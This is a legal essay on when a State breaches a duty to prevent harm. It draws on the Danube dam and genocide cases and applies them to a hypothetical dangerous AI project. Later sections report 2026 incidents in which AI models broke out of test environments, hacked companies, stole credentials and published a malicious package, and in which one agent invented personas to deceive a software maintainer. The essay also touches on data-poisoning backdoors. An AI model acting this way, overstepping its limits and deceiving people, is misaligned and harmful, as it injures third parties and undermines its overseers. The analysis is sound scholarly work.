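It is hard to tell a duty of due diligence from a duty to prevent a given event. Ago's standard example of a duty to prevent an event was the protection of embassies, yet the Vienna Convention requires "appropriate steps", which are a matter of conduct. The 1958 promise about radioactive waste was also a promise to take measures, but he read it as aimed at an event. He treated the duty concerning subversive groups as one of conduct, although one could just as easily call it a duty to prevent an event, namely the group's establishment.

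Ago's test does not resolve such cases. A State that does everything it should commits no breach even if violence follows, whether its duty was to guard an embassy or to break up a training camp. The two duties lead to different results only when the State does nothing and, by luck, no violence follows. Ago found a breach if the State had tolerated the camp but none if it had left the embassy unguarded. The test was meant to decide this situation, but describing the prevention of violence as the direct object of one duty and an indirect effect of the other merely restates the conclusion.

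A better reason to treat them differently is that a training camp already exists, and the government next door has to live beside people who are preparing to overthrow it, while an unguarded embassy may face no threat at all. But this argument depends on how real the danger is and has little to do with how the duty is written. If a crowd has announced that it will storm the embassy tomorrow and the police go home tonight, the ambassador is in much the same position as the government next to the camp. The argument therefore leads back to Reuter's proposal that a State is in breach when it can define a risk precisely and takes no precautions.

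Reuter's example to the International Law Commission on 12 May 1978 was a convention that obliges States to legislate against racial discrimination. He asked whether a State that passed no such law was not already in breach, even if no discrimination had yet appeared. This example is easy for the middle view because the convention names the required measure. A convention that simply obliges States to prevent racial discrimination is harder. Ago and Reuter disagreed about whether a State that has no law against discrimination, and so has done nothing to fulfil that duty, is already in breach.

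Customary duties raise a further problem for this view. They have no authoritative text, so the answer would depend on how a judge happens to phrase the duty. The Court described the customary duty that Albania breached as a duty to notify and to warn. It could instead have described a duty to keep ships from harm, which would have changed the date of the breach.

Judges sometimes decide when a duty is breached even if the duty is written down. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids inhuman treatment but does not mention extradition. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain would breach this ban if it sent a man to the United States, where he faced a real risk of such treatment while awaiting execution. As the International Law Commission noted, the breach would be Britain's own. Britain would commit it by handing him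 over, whatever happened to him afterwards. The ban's wording would equally have allowed the judges to find a breach only once the ill-treatment occurred, so they relied on the ban's purpose.

The weapons treaties' express bans on development and conspiracy are weak evidence that a plain duty to prevent does not reach the early stages, though a defender of the event requirement might cite them for that. Those bans mostly concern what a State does itself, so drafters would have needed them even if carelessness about other people's conduct were already wrongful.

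Still, a lawyer can redescribe a duty only so far. Interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, read in context and in light of its purpose. Nobody can plausibly read "develop" as "use", or a duty to accept inspectors as a duty to avoid nuclear war. Where a treaty names the act, the middle view is hard to dispute, and Ago and Reuter would both have accepted it. It gives much less guidance where a State must "prevent" something or take "appropriate" measures against it, because the interpreter then needs a reason beyond the words themselves to choose a reading.

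### How far the 2007 judgment and the 2025 opinion fit together

The middle view explains part of the difference between the two decisions. Genocide is a defined crime, so a court can ask whether and when it occurred. Article I of the Genocide Convention commits States "to prevent" it, without mentioning particular measures. Much of the climate opinion concerns duties that are structured differently. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, parties must "prepare, communicate and maintain" national climate plans and "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving them. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court held that parties must "act with due diligence in taking measures" under the agreement. A party that publishes no plan or pursues no measures is in breach whatever happens to the temperature, and this does not conflict with the Bosnian judgment.

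The reconciliation is much less convincing for the customary duty in paragraph 409 of the opinion, which is to prevent significant harm to the environment. Such harm is as much an event as genocide is, so on the wording alone, Article 14(3) should apply to both duties or to neither. One can reply that the environmental duty is a duty to exercise due diligence, meant to prevent harm. But in 2007 the Court described the duty to prevent genocide in almost the same way and still held that a State breaches it only if genocide occurs.

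The International Court of Justice has itself linked the two areas. In paragraph 175 of the climate opinion, it cited *Pulp Mills* and the due diligence passage in the Bosnian judgment as earlier instances where it had distinguished conduct from result. It called the distinction useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one". If a duty can have features of both, classifying it as one or the other is not a reliable way to date its breach.

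The middle view also cannot explain why a court would reach different answers about a single duty. The dispute over Costa Rica's road and paragraph 409 concerned essentially the same customary duty. In 2015 the Court dismissed the claim because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, while in 2025 it mentioned only a lack of diligence. And if the Myanmar judgment did move the breach of the duty to prevent genocide back to the moment when a State ignores a serious risk, the Court made that change even though the wording of the duty had stayed the same since 1948.

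## When preparation becomes a breach: the Danube dam case

A State usually has to prepare before it does something unlawful, and lawyers need to know when that preparation becomes a breach. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), about a dam on the Danube. The Court held that Czechoslovakia violated its treaty with Hungary only when it diverted the river, not while it was building the dam. Hungary had given notice to end the treaty five months before the diversion, which the Court held was too early.

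### How the joint project broke down

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest to generate electricity, improve navigation and protect the banks from floods. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would direct water into a canal on the Czechoslovak side to drive a large power station at Gabčíkovo. A smaller station would stand downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary. The two States were to own the main works jointly and share the benefits equally.

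The project drew intense criticism in Hungary, partly because of the risks to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. The government suspended work at Nagymaros on 13 May 1989 and abandoned it on 27 October. It also stopped work at Dunakiliti, without which the Gabčíkovo station would have no water.

On 30 October Czechoslovakia warned that it would build a provisional substitute on its own territory if Hungary did not return to the treaty. A year later it had several options, but only one, which became known as Variant C, did not need Hungary's cooperation. The new dam would stand about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, at Čunovo, where both banks belonged to Czechoslovakia.

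Construction of the dam began in November 1991. Hungary wanted work to stop while experts studied the project, and Czechoslovakia refused. In March 1992 the Hungarian parliament authorised the government to end the treaty if work continued after 30 April. The Czechoslovak prime minister wrote on 23 April that he would not suspend the work, but that the two States could still reach an agreement before the river was dammed in October. On 19 May Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May.

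Czechoslovakia began to close the riverbed on 23 October, when the Danube is usually at its lowest. Workers laid a bridge of barges across the river and dropped large stones into the water, diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the flow into the canal. Hungary applied to the Court the same day but acknowledged that the Court had no basis for jurisdiction. The case went ahead only because Hungary and the newly independent Slovakia agreed in April 1993 to submit it. In the same agreement they promised not to ask for provisional measures.

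### Why Hungary's notice came too early

The Court first found that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its works. Hungary had pleaded necessity, a defence that requires a grave and imminent peril, but the Court considered the environmental dangers too uncertain in 1989 to be imminent.

The diversion was unlawful too. The treaty provided for a joint system, but Czechoslovakia ran Variant C alone and took most of a shared river for its own use. The diversion was not a lawful countermeasure either, because it was out of proportion to Hungary's wrongful act.

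In paragraph 79 the Court explained that the building work was different because, until October 1992, Czechoslovakia had only carried out works on its own territory and could still have abandoned them if the two States had reached an agreement. The works therefore did not "predetermine the final decision". The Court added that preparatory actions often precede a wrongful act and should not be confused with the act itself.

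In paragraph 108, the Court applied this to Hungary's notice. A party may end a two-party treaty if the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating an essential provision. On 19 May, Czechoslovakia had been building for about six months but had not yet diverted any of the river under Variant C. Hungary therefore had no breach to invoke, and its notice was "premature".

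In paragraph 109 the Court noted that Hungary's notice was to take effect after only six days, and that Czechoslovakia's acts had not injured Hungary by the day it gave notice or the day the notice was to take effect. The remark about injury is puzzling, since a breach does not generally require damage. It is probably best read as a further sign that Hungary had acted hastily.

Hungary's notice of termination would have failed anyway, because the Court held in paragraph 110 that Hungary had prejudiced its right to end the treaty by breaking it first. But the two States had asked the Court whether Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed with Variant C in November 1991, so the Court's view of the building work was part of its decision.

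### A divided bench

The judges voted as follows on the questions about the past.

| Finding | Votes | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary was not entitled to abandon its works in 1989 | 14 to 1 | Herczegh |
| Czechoslovakia was entitled to proceed with Variant C in November 1991 | 9 to 6 | Schwebel, Bedjaoui, Ranjeva, Herczegh, Fleischhauer, Rezek |
| Czechoslovakia was not entitled to operate it from October 1992 | 10 to 5 | Oda, Koroma, Vereshchetin, Parra-Aranguren, Skubiszewski |
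| Hungary's notice did not end the treaty | 11 to 4 | Schwebel, Herczegh, Fleischhauer, Rezek |

Only four of the fifteen judges (Weeramantry, Guillaume, Shi and Kooijmans) voted that building the dam was lawful but operating it was not. Six voted against Czechoslovakia on both points and five voted for it on both. Those five thought Czechoslovakia could lawfully operate the dam, so they had no reason to object to its construction, and the vote therefore doesn't show that eleven judges rejected the distinction between preparation and breach.

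The five had different reasons. Oda (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda*, could not accept the two conclusions together. Skubiszewski (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Skubiszewski*, thought the finding on operation was too general and would have separated Czechoslovakia's right to run works on its own territory from its responsibility for taking most of the water.

Among the six, Ranjeva (1997), in *Opinion dissidente de M. Ranjeva*, asked how building something could be lawful if operating it was unlawful, since public works are built to be operated. Schwebel (1997), in *Declaration of President Schwebel*, also considered construction and operation "inseparable" and thought the breach was already "in train" when Hungary gave notice. He had debated Ago's rule in the International Law Commission in 1978 and was now president of the Court.

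This argument from purpose goes too far. A man who buys a crowbar to break into a house has not yet broken in, and he may still use it to open a crate. The dam at Čunovo also had a lawful use. The Court wanted the two countries to operate it jointly, as the treaty required, which would have made no sense if the structure itself had been wrongful.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (Fleischhauer, 1997) offers two better arguments, the first of which rests on good faith. A State that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object even before the treaty enters into force, so a State already bound by the treaty must surely not do so either. In his view, Czechoslovakia broke this duty by starting works designed to frustrate the joint project. This argument is about which duty applied. If the treaty forbade steps that would defeat its object, such a step was itself a breach and not just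 preparation for one.

He also argued that the wrongful act lasted from November 1991 to October 1992. Hungary would not return to the project and Czechoslovakia was determined to dam the river at the next low water, so both had passed "the point of no return" when construction began.

The letters he quoted support him only in part. In March 1992 Czechoslovakia wrote that it would stop the work if Hungary resumed its obligations or the two agreed on another solution, but the Slovak prime minister insisted that any solution must bring the Gabčíkovo power station into operation. Czechoslovakia was therefore willing to give up a unilateral diversion but not the power station. The diversion was unlawful largely because it was unilateral, so the majority had good reason to think the breach could still be avoided.

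Fleischhauer also argued that even if the notice was premature, the damming in October cured the defect. Hungary could have sent the notice again, and he called it "extraordinary formalism" to insist on this. He relied on two cases from the 1920s in which the Court's predecessor overlooked a similar defect in a lawsuit. But a treaty partner needs to know whether the treaty still binds it, which is a reason to be stricter about notices than about lawsuits. If an early notice could become valid later, a State might send one at the first sign of trouble.

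### The International Law Commission's test

Four years later the International Law Commission used the judgment in paragraph 13 of its commentary on Article 14, where it distinguished a breach that has occurred from one that is "merely apprehended or imminent". The Commission wrote that preparation for an event such as the diversion of a river "is not necessarily wrongful", unless a rule forbids the threat or attempt itself.

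The Commission then turned the Court's phrase into a test. Preparatory conduct is not a breach if it does not predetermine the final decision. Whether it does depends on the facts and the primary rule, and the Commission thought no formula could settle this in advance.

The Commission's wording suggests that preparation is a breach if it predetermines the decision, although the Commission did not expressly say so. The Court gave this idea some support in paragraph 88, where it approved the works of November 1991 only "in so far as" they left the decision open. But it had also relied on the fact that Variant C "had not in fact been applied" before the damming. In May 1992 the decision was still open and the river had not been diverted, so the Court did not have to decide whether a State would be in breach if it had committed itself irrevocably but had not yet acted.

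The test also has narrower authority than the citations suggest, because the Court supported its distinction in paragraph 79 by quoting the Commission's earlier commentaries, and the Commission then cited the Court in 2001.

A decision is apparently not predetermined just because a State is very likely to go ahead. The Court treated Czechoslovakia's decision as open even though it knew that the country had invested vast sums, that leaving the system unused would cause considerable losses and that the government had refused for months to suspend the work. The test therefore seems to be whether a State can still turn back.

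### Refusing to perform in advance

Contract law in some countries gives more protection to a party who can see a breach coming. In an English case of 1853, an employer hired a man to accompany him on a tour from 1 June but wrote on 11 May that he no longer needed him. The man sued before June, and the court allowed the claim. Under this doctrine, called anticipatory breach, a party may end the contract and claim damages at once if the other definitively refuses to perform before performance is due. The International Law Commission noted that German law reached a similar result by treating such a refusal as a "positive breach of contract".

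The Commission thought there "appears to be no equivalent in international law". The closest rule it found was Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which counts an unjustified repudiation of a treaty as a material breach. A State could repudiate a treaty before performance was due, and the other party could then respond without waiting.

Repudiation is unlikely to help a State that fears a neighbour's carelessness. It requires something like a rejection of the treaty, but a careless government usually says it accepts its duties and is fulfilling them. Czechoslovakia always maintained that the 1977 treaty was in force. Hungary argued that both sides had repudiated it by their conduct. The Court replied that a treaty does not end just because both parties have broken it.

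Ending the treaty is also of little use where the treaty exists to prevent harm, because it releases the other State from its promise. Someone whose caterer cancels wants to be free to hire another, but a State downstream of a dangerous factory wants its neighbour to keep its promise to supervise the factory.

### When a breach reaches back in time

Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility deals with composite acts, meaning a series of acts or omissions that a rule defines as wrongful when taken together. The International Law Commission gives genocide, apartheid and crimes against humanity as examples. The breach occurs once the series includes enough acts or omissions to constitute the wrong, and it is then treated as having begun with the first of them.

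Suppose officials begin killing members of a minority in March as part of a plan to destroy it, and the killings amount to genocide only in May. Until May, the first killing's status as part of a genocide is "equivocal", in the Commission's word, although the killing is already unlawful under other rules. From May onwards, the genocide counts as having begun in March. The Commission thought the prohibition would otherwise lose some of its effect. If the duty came into force only in April, the breach could begin no earlier than the first killing after that.

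The Danube breach does not go back to November 1991 in the same way, because Czechoslovakia's wrong was the diversion, which was unlawful by itself, without the year of construction. Fleischhauer, too, relied on the idea of a continuing act, not a composite one.

A careless State's omissions do not usually form a composite act either. The Commission distinguished the elements of a wrong from the evidence for it. A single act of racial discrimination is a breach, even if a claimant needs to show a pattern of similar acts to prove that it was discriminatory. Similarly, ten missed inspections may prove that a State is not supervising a factory with due diligence, but they are evidence of the breach rather than elements of it.

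Even where Article 15 applies, it does little to help a State prevent the harm, because nobody can rely on the earlier date until the series is complete. That date matters mainly afterwards, for example in deciding how much of the injury the wrongdoer must repair.

### Projects that are hard to reverse

Hungary's complaint of a breach was premature in May 1992, and by the time the Court ruled in 1997, Hungary could no longer have the dam removed. The Court wrote that ordering the demolition of the works at Čunovo would be "altogether out of touch with reality", because the existing structures could serve the treaty's aims. Hungary gained a right to share in operating the dam and to receive compensation for the diversion, but it owed compensation for abandoning its own works.

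A government that wants to finish a controversial project therefore has a reason to hurry. In *Opinion dissidente de M. Herczegh*, Herczegh (1997) wrote that some Hungarian leaders sped up the work in February 1989 so they could tell opponents it was too late to stop. He also wrote that Czechoslovakia's main argument for the project in 1991 was that it was almost complete. Under the Commission's test, such a claim could count against the government that makes it, because if it really is too late to stop and the planned result is unlawful, the government may already have predetermined the decision.

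A dam is a fairly easy case because its builders can leave the river alone until the last day. Suppose instead that a State has bred a genetically altered insect that will destroy its neighbour's crops. The State can kill the insects while they are in a laboratory, but nobody can recover them after their release, though they may take three years to reach the border. If the test is whether the State can still turn back, the breach occurs on release. If the event, the destruction of the crops, must happen first, the breach occurs three years later, and the neighbour can only wait until then.

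The earlier date seems better here, because the main reason for waiting was that the State might change its mind. But the example assumes that the insects will certainly do the damage. In many dangerous projects, people may know that a step is irreversible but not whether it will cause harm. The Court did not face this problem, since closing the riverbed was certain to divert the water. It acknowledged in paragraph 140 that environmental damage is often irreversible and that prevention is therefore necessary, but it applied this only to the project's future operation.

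### From a State's own act to a failure to prevent

Czechoslovakia had a duty not to divert the river unilaterally, and it controlled when the diversion would happen. A duty to prevent usually concerns danger from someone else, such as a private company. A company that builds a dangerous plant may be preparing the event, but a government that never inspects the plant is only failing to act.

A careless government that owes due diligence therefore cannot use paragraph 79 as a defence. The paragraph supports Ago's view if the State only has to prevent a given event, but the Danube case cannot show which kind of duty a State has.

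The International Law Commission nevertheless seems to have meant its test to apply to both. It wrote that "occurs" in paragraphs 1 and 3 of Article 14 was intended to cover the various possibilities. For duties to prevent, the natural question would be whether the State can still stop the event, whoever is causing it.

Suppose a company fills a reservoir behind a cracked dam in January, and engineers find that they cannot drain it before the spring melt bursts the dam in April. A State that carelessly allowed this has lost its last chance to prevent the flood, so on this reading it would be in breach in January, though Article 14(3), read literally, puts the breach in April. This reading is a possible compromise between Ago and his critics, but no court appears to have adopted it. It would also do little about most carelessness, because a government can usually still correct its mistakes.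 If the company could drain the reservoir in a week, the State would not be in breach, however long it had ignored the crack.

The judgment also does not make the building stage lawful for every purpose, because a specific duty may apply earlier. Costa Rica, for example, breached its duty to assess environmental effects as soon as it started building its road.

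## Whether an unfinished AI project already breaches a duty

Like the Danube dam, a dangerous AI project develops in stages, and the host State can usually stop it until quite late. Whether that State is already in breach depends on which duty it owes and which of the three views about timing is right. The duties that might apply come from environmental law, the law on the use of territory, and a Council of Europe convention on AI that is not yet in force. None of these duties forbids a State from building advanced AI or letting a company build it, and no treaty in force appears to do so either.

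### An example with dates

On 1 March 2027 the government of State A approves a large data centre. On 1 September a private company starts training an AI model there. On 10 February 2028 the company's engineers find that the model can break into the control systems of power grids without human help, and they tell the government. The government has the legal power to stop the project but does nothing. On 1 April the company releases the model to the public. On 15 July criminals use it to shut down the power grid in State B for four days, and patients die in B's hospitals.

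Neither the company nor the criminals act for State A, so B has to complain about A's own failure to regulate or intervene. B can do that only if A owed it a duty.

### The duties that might apply

The first possibility is the customary duty to prevent significant harm. Courts have developed it for rivers, the sea and the climate, but none appears to have applied it to software. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice described it as a duty to protect the environment, and a power cut is not environmental harm in any ordinary sense. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities are a little wider, but they cover only the risk of harm through an activity's "physical consequences". A power cut at a hospital is a physical consequence, but the duty is still hard to apply because the harm to B also depended on what the criminals chose to do, whereas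 smoke from a smelter drifts across a border by itself.

B could reply that the duty exists because a State should not let risky activities on its territory injure its neighbours, whether through smoke, water or anything else. This is a sensible argument for extending the duty, but B would also have to show that States accept the extension as law.

The second possibility is the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against the rights of other States, which the Court applied in the Corfu Channel case. This duty isn't confined to the environment, so it fits the example better. But A must have the necessary knowledge. In February A learns that the model is dangerous, not that anyone plans to use it against B, whereas the Court found that Albania must have known of actual mines in a particular channel. According to the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of international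 law in cyberspace, the equivalent duty there does not oblige States to take general preventive measures.

It is also unclear which intrusions violate another State's rights. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments' positions into three groups. France and the African Union hold that a State violates another's sovereignty whenever it enters computer systems there without permission. Most Western States require some effect, such as physical damage or loss of functionality. Britain does not accept that such a rule on sovereignty exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Shutting down a power grid would be serious under most of these approaches, but a break-in that only copies data might not violate any right. These positions also concern intrusions by States, so B would need a further argument to apply them to criminals using a product from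 A.

The third possibility is the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to those three values. Where appropriate, the measures must include testing before a system's first use. Parties must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention itself bans none.

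Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the example, this research exclusion probably covers most of what happens before the release on 1 April. It is also doubtful whether A's duties under a human rights convention would extend to hospital patients in B.

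Parties must "address" the risks from private companies but may choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains three declarations about how parties will do this. The European Union will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A party that does nothing about these risks would be in breach, but one with weak rules could probably argue that those rules are enough.

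The database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member States. It still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member States, because the European Union is not one. Until the convention enters into force, signatories must not defeat its purpose, but they do not have to carry out Article 16.

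### The example under each view

The table assumes that the customary duties extend to AI, which is uncertain, and that the convention is in force for A, which it is not.

| Stage | No breach until the event | A failure of care is the breach | It depends on how the duty is written | Duty at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027: A approves the data centre | No | Only if A could already foresee a serious risk and ignored it | Only if a rule required an assessment before approval | Preventing significant harm |
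| 1 September: training starts | No | Possibly, if A has no means of learning about the risks | No, since no duty mentions training | Preventing significant harm |
| 10 February 2028: tests reveal the danger | No | Yes, once A has had a reasonable time to react | Yes for a duty of due diligence; no for a duty to prevent a given event | Preventing significant harm; use of territory, if A knows enough |
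| 1 April: the company releases the model | No | Yes, and the breach continues | As in February; also yes under the convention if A has no risk-management measures | The same duties, and the AI convention |
| 15 July: the grid fails in B | Yes, if A's care was inadequate | Yes, and B can now claim compensation if A's failure caused its losses | Yes, if A's care was inadequate | The customary duties; the AI convention only if it protects people in B |

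The data centre is the weakest basis for a claim. The same building could be used to forecast the weather, and a government that approves it may not know what its tenants will train. Forecasting what a model will be able to do is also much harder than estimating how much soil Costa Rica's road might wash into the river. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, points out that developers themselves have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when people improve it or give it better tools. One assessment in March 2027 would therefore give A very little information, so a careful government would require repeated tests.

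By February the danger is specific, and the people who measured it have told the government. A would need time, perhaps days or a few weeks, to check the finding and decide what to do. If A had still done nothing by the release seven weeks later, its inaction would be hard to defend. If carelessness is itself a breach, B has several months in which to demand that A act. On the first view, B has no such claim before 15 July, and would never have had one if the criminals had been arrested on 14 July.

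Under the third view, the answer is clear only for the convention. Article 16 requires measures, so a party that has none is in breach from the day the convention binds it, even if every AI system on its territory is harmless. That date doesn't depend on the stages of A's project. For the customary duties, the answer again depends on how a judge phrases them.

### Which event?

On the first view, B's position depends on what A had to prevent. If A had to prevent significant harm, the event is the power cut. If A had to prevent a loss of control over AI, the event might happen months earlier, for instance when a model copies itself to computers that its developers cannot reach. If A had to keep AI systems out of other people's computers, even a minor intrusion during a test would count as the event.

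A court cannot simply pick the earliest of these events, because the duty to prevent harm requires significant harm, and the duty about territory requires an act against another State's rights. No existing duty mentions loss of control, and the phrase is vague. It might mean that a model has disobeyed an instruction, left its test environment or become impossible to switch off. Only the last comes close to what people fear. The first two have already happened, but they caused far less harm than a power grid failure would.

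### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026), the models found weaknesses in the company's servers and stole login details to cheat on OpenAI's test.

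The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In each case the model had to find a piece of hidden information on a simulated network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

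In the incident that now worries Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In another incident, an older model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

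Other developers had similar incidents. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold reported for CNN that Meta's Muse Spark had exploited a security weakness at another company after the testing firm Irregular mistakenly connected the model to the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that Google had confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the errors at Meta and Anthropic with the OpenAI case, in which the agent itself found a way onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability.

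The intrusions were real, but they were far from a loss of control in which nobody can stop an AI system. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning failures to make a model behave as its developers intend. In September Anthropic (2026) was more critical, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet in all the incidents the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Nothing suggests that the company would have been unable to switch them off if anyone had been watching.

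These incidents matter mainly as warnings. By the autumn of 2026, a government that hosted one of these developers could hardly defend itself against a charge of carelessness by saying it had seen no sign of danger. In July, however, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that most governments had declined to require safeguards against losing control of AI agents. That alone does not prove carelessness, since a government may supervise companies in other ways, but each further disclosure makes inaction harder to justify.

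In the September assessment, Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. That admission would help a host State, because if good tests can miss a danger, a government that insisted on them may have taken due care even though harm followed.

Intrusions like these are much harder to date than a mob's attack on an embassy. An incident from January 2026 was found only in August, because the first search of some 141,000 test records had missed it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything wrong. If such an intrusion put a State in breach, the breach would have a date, but for months nobody would know there was anything to stop or repair.

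### Did any of them cross a border?

International responsibility usually requires a wrong to another State, and most published accounts omit where the victims were. Anthropic does not name the victims' countries. Hugging Face and OpenAI have their headquarters in the United States, although the servers may be elsewhere. Anyone in the world could have downloaded the PyPI package, so some of the 15 systems may well have been abroad.

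The best-documented crossing began at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government laboratory that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it set several models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

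In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented people to vouch for it. Reuters (2026) identified the person who warned the project about the hidden malware as Sinan Can Demir, a Turkish student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The agent publicly insisted that he was wrong, then returned under a second name, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its own claim. Demir briefly doubted his judgement but held firm, and the project's creator rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the agents' actions had limited effects.

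AISI is part of the British State, so its decision to give the agents internet access was Britain's own conduct, not a failure to prevent a private company's conduct. It is harder to say whether the agent's lies were also Britain's conduct, because nobody had told it to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. Under the Articles, a State is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their instructions. A court might treat the agent the same way, or as a tool whose operators are responsible for what it does.

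Even so, the United States would have a weak claim, because the incident crossed a border but did not clearly breach any international obligation. It caused no significant harm. The African Union's position covers unauthorised access by a State to systems in another country, but here the agent opened accounts on a public website and proposed a change that the project's creator was free to refuse. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, which is not the same as breaking into its systems. Britain doesn't accept the rule on sovereignty in any case.

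### When the event cannot be undone

The hardest objection to the event requirement concerns catastrophes. Suppose the model in the example spreads beyond anyone's control and does vast, permanent damage instead of causing a four-day power cut. On the first view, A breaches its duty only when this happens. By then it is pointless for B to demand that A start supervising the company, and compensation may be inadequate or, in the worst case, have no surviving claimant.

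A defender of the rule would cite the Bosnian judgment and answer that the duty binds A long before A breaches it. A is legally required to act from February onwards, and B can remind A of its duty or, if a court has jurisdiction, seek an order.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the event requirement permits carelessness, but it barely addresses remedies. If nobody can hold A responsible until it is too late, the duty works only as far as A chooses to respect it, and the most worrying governments are those that choose not to. B may also have no court to turn to. The AI convention, for instance, lets its parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

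The reversibility test, under which a breach occurs once a State can no longer turn back, dates the breach earlier in some cases. Suppose that on 1 April the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy them, and Kurosaki notes that weights cannot be recalled once they have left their developer's control. A would have lost its last chance to contain the model and would be in breach that day, three and a half months before the harm. If the company kept the weights and let customers use the model through its own servers, the company could still withdraw the model, and A would not be in breach yet.

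But this helps B little, because the breach would begin only when A could no longer prevent the danger. Before then, B could not demand that A end a breach. B could make that demand while A could still prevent the danger only if A had a duty of care that it could breach earlier, or a specific duty to act earlier.

Finding a breach early is also problematic because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A court would have to decide whether the risk of something that has never happened was serious enough to require action, and a State that had fallen behind in AI could use the accusation to slow down a rival. These concerns are strongest when the claim rests on a general prediction that advanced AI may escape human control, and much weaker in February 2028, when the company's engineers have measured and reported a particular ability. Reuter proposed in 1978 that a State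 must take precautions in proportion to a risk it can define beforehand. His proposal would cover the test result but probably not the general prediction.

### Moving the date by treaty

States could avoid much of this argument by agreeing to ban defined conduct. A treaty that required them to "prevent loss of control over AI" would repeat the dispute about when the breach occurs. A ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would also be a ban on an outcome. Nobody can be sure that a given project will produce such a system until the system exists, and by then a finding of breach may be of little use.

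MIRI's essay explains why lines of this kind work badly. It criticises a proposal to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, but a treaty would also need a line that States could recognise. Its main example is a line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without human help. Once a developer crosses that line, there may be very little time left to respond. The developer could also approach it in steps that each seem too small to justify a reaction. A model built to write ordinary software may turn out to be good at AI research as well. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance, when even the developer may not know what its model can do. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, both of which outsiders can observe more easily.

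In November 2025 researchers at the institute published a draft international agreement along these lines. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, far fewer than the leading models of the time needed, and would require States to track AI chips. If A had joined such a treaty and the company's run passed the limit in October 2027, the breach could date from that month, four months before anyone tested the model. Even Ago could accept that date if the treaty obliged A to prevent such runs, because the run would then be the event A had to prevent.

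The verb would still matter, as it does in the treaties on dumping at sea. If parties must "prohibit" large training runs, A is in breach once it misses the deadline for passing a law. If they must "ensure" that no such run takes place, A might be in breach when a company secretly exceeds the limit, however good A's inspectors are. If they must take all reasonable measures to prevent such runs, careful supervision is a defence. Drafters could also require parties to report each large run in advance and to admit inspectors. A party that failed to report would be in breach on a known date, and the reports would help the other parties detect other breaches.

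Kurosaki makes a comparable argument about cyber intrusions. Someone who corrupts a model's training data can give it a hidden flaw that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Researchers showed that $60 could have paid for poisoning parts of the datasets used to train major models. A rule that requires harmful effects protects the victim only after the flaw is triggered, perhaps years later, whereas a rule against unauthorised access protects the victim as soon as the intruder gets in. The parallel is imperfect because unauthorised access already wrongs somebody, while a large training run may wrong nobody.

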